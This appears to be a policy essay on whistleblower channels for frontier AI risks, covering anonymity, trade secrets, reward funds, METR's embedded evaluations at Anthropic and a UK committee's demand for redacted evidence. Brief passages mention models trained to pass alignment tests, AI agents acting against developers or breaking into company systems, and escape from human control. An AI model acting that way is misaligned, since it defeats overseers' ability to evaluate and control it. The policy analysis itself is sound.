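Removing an engineer's name from her report may not hide her identity. If she reported a skipped safety test and only six people could see the test log, her manager can narrow the source to those six as soon as an investigator asks for the log. The office that received her report could request a broader set of records, such as every safety test from the last quarter, so that the request doesn't point to her. That takes more of the company's time, but it may also reveal other missing tests.

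Anonymity can also weaken a whistleblower's case if the company retaliates. She would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company could say it never knew who had reported. Ganz and Koch propose protecting people whom an employer merely suspects of whistleblowing. The office could also give each anonymous reporter a dated receipt with a secret code. She could later use it to prove what she reported and when, while staying anonymous until then.

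### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret to an official or a lawyer, if they do it in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer meets that condition because she suspects a violation of SB 53, but the evaluator doesn't, since the danger he found is legal.

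A state could forbid retaliation for reports of lawful dangers and change its own trade secret law to protect them, but only Congress can extend the federal immunity to cover them. Until it does, the evaluator would be safest reporting what the model can do but not how the company built it.

Wilson and colleagues think many reports would involve no trade secret. The finding that a model is dangerous may not qualify as one, for example, even if the company's testing method does. They also argue that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets. The risk is greater in AI than in most industries, though, because a copied file of model weights could be worth billions. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a carelessly written law could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees and calling the transfer whistleblowing.

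Protecting only confidential reports to officials deals with most of that risk. The office could also ask at first for just a short summary of the danger, the model involved and the records that would confirm it. Weights, training methods and harmful instructions would stay with the company until an investigator with suitable security asked to see them.

Employees also need to know that their contracts don't forbid them to report. A rule that cancels a restrictive contract only after someone has reported does little for employees who believe the contract binds them and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal for a company to use any agreement that could reasonably be understood to restrict protected reports. They took the idea from the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on in 2024.

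### Who reads the reports

Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving AI reports have technical experts, or quick access to them. California has begun to hire some. One person who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another contributor is now at Anthropic and an adviser to the study is at OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is. An office that hires from this pool will need rules about its staff's former employers and future jobs.

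Even good experts may disagree about what a report means. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgements.

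Triage staff should open an inquiry when a report identifies a danger that would be serious if it were real, and when a particular record would help to confirm it. If they first had to determine whether the model is dangerous, they could spend months on a question that the field can't answer. The reports of the skipped test and of the evaluator's finding about explosives both easily meet this standard.

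### Paying when penalties are small

People who report chip smuggling could earn far more than those who report under SB 53. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information.

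Paying informants a percentage of the fine works well for export control violations because the fine can grow with the size of the deal. The maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an informant who exposed a $50 million shipment could cause a fine of up to $100 million and earn between $10 million and $30 million. Smuggling also leaves invoices, shipping records and serial numbers, so officials can check a tip without judging how dangerous anything is. Many people who know about the smuggling live abroad, and Beri and Baker suggest offering visas to foreign informants.

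The engineer's report would lead to a small fine at most, and the evaluator's report would lead to none. A legislature could instead pay rewards from a fund that doesn't depend on penalties. Since the 1980s, the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme has paid for information that helps prevent terrorist attacks, whether or not anyone is fined.

For example, ten large AI developers could each pay $1 million a year into a fund. The fund would pay $100,000 for a report that leads officials to confirm a serious hidden danger, and up to $2 million if the danger is grave enough to stop or delay a release. A single $2 million award would use a fifth of the year's money, so the fund would have to build a reserve.

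Such a fund would correct the worst fault of percentage rewards, which pay nothing when somebody prevents a disaster. But it would lose a useful check, because a company can contest the facts before it pays a fine, whereas officials would award money from the fund without proving that anyone had done wrong. They might favour lawyers they knew or the kinds of danger they found most interesting. Publishing a short, anonymised explanation of each award would help outsiders spot such favouritism.

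People could also manufacture dangers to claim a reward. A researcher who knows how to provoke a model into bad behaviour could produce an alarming transcript in an afternoon. The fund should pay only when the company's own records confirm the danger, and never pay somebody who created it for the reward. Beri and Baker recommend keeping a reward below the sanction, so that an informant and a company can't profit by staging a violation and sharing the money. A fund without sanctions can't use that safeguard, though few companies would stage a grave danger for a share of $2 million.

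Beri and Baker also suggest that auditors, who already have reasons to find wrongdoing, might not need the same rewards as everyone else. Outside evaluators need protection more than money, because a company would have an easy way to discredit an evaluator who stood to earn $2 million from an alarming result.

For senior employees, reducing what they stand to lose by reporting may work better than increasing the reward. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether a dismissed whistleblower can recover unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues propose making companies that retaliate pay double the lost compensation, explicitly including equity. Taxpayers and companies that don't retaliate would pay nothing.

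### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. OpenAI announced arrangements with four outside assessors the following month.

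These evaluators know more than almost any other outsider about what happens inside a frontier developer. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though confidential information must be removed and publication may be delayed.

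METR's first reports under the new arrangement came out on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had deep access, publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had reached the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought it plausible that they already had.

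METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

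Redactions were lighter in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Research speed is more commercially sensitive, which may explain the difference.

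A committee of the British House of Commons soon tried to get the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the material could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the report from the public but not from a parliamentary committee.

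Byrne's distinction is sound and applies to reporting channels generally. A company can protect its secrets from competitors while sharing them with officials who can store them safely. But officials need legal power to make the company share them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

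So embedded evaluators can alert officials, but mostly by publishing. An official who reads that METR disagrees with a company about a threshold, and that particular evidence is missing, knows what to demand. An attorney general with subpoena power could demand the items listed in METR's table of withheld evidence. But publication is too slow for an emergency, and the evaluator in the third test report might not be allowed to publish the details that would make officials take him seriously.

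The companies could fix part of this themselves. Their agreements with evaluators could explicitly allow evaluators to take any serious danger, with the unredacted evidence, to a named public authority, and bar the company from editing or delaying what they send. If the agreements already allow this, the companies should publish the clause so that evaluators and officials know about it.

A legislature could go further by creating a duty to report. American securities law has had one for company auditors since 1995. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act with a material effect on the accounts, and sees that management has not dealt with it, must report this to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send that report to the SEC within another business day.

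An AI version could be triggered by a substantial and specific danger instead of an illegal act. The evaluator would tell the developer's board about the explosives problem, and the board would have a day to inform the designated office. If it didn't, the evaluator would inform the office himself. A duty would also protect him better than a right, because nobody could accuse him of choosing to betray the company. Auditors have rarely used their version, though, perhaps because the threat of a report makes boards act, or because auditors are reluctant to report a paying client.

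METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, so a strict duty to report could lead developers to refuse access to evaluators. Such a duty would have to come with compulsory audits. While access is voluntary, a clear right to contact officials is the more realistic first step.

### Matching information to triggers

| What somebody knows | Who is likely to know it | Trigger that suits it | What the channel needs |
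|---|---|---|---|
| A required document or assessment is missing | Watchdogs, journalists, rivals | Petition, then a citizen suit in state court if officials refuse | Published reasons and a deadline |
| The company secretly skipped a promised test | Employees, contractors | Confidential report with a duty to answer | Quick access to logs; review of refusals; a reward from a fund |
| A model is seriously dangerous but no law is broken | Safety staff, evaluators | Protected report to a technical office | A "substantial and specific" standard; power to see test records |
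| An evaluator's published findings leave out key evidence | Embedded evaluators | Direct report to officials, or a duty to report once audits are compulsory | No company control over what officials receive |
| An AI agent has broken into a company's systems | The victim | The victim's own lawsuit, and a report to the authorities | Logs of the attack; a duty on the developer to disclose it |
| Somebody is smuggling AI chips | Resellers, shippers, finance staff | Reward set as a share of the fine | Anonymous reporting; help for informants abroad |
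| AI development in general is too risky | Anyone | Public consultation and elected representatives | No individual investigation |
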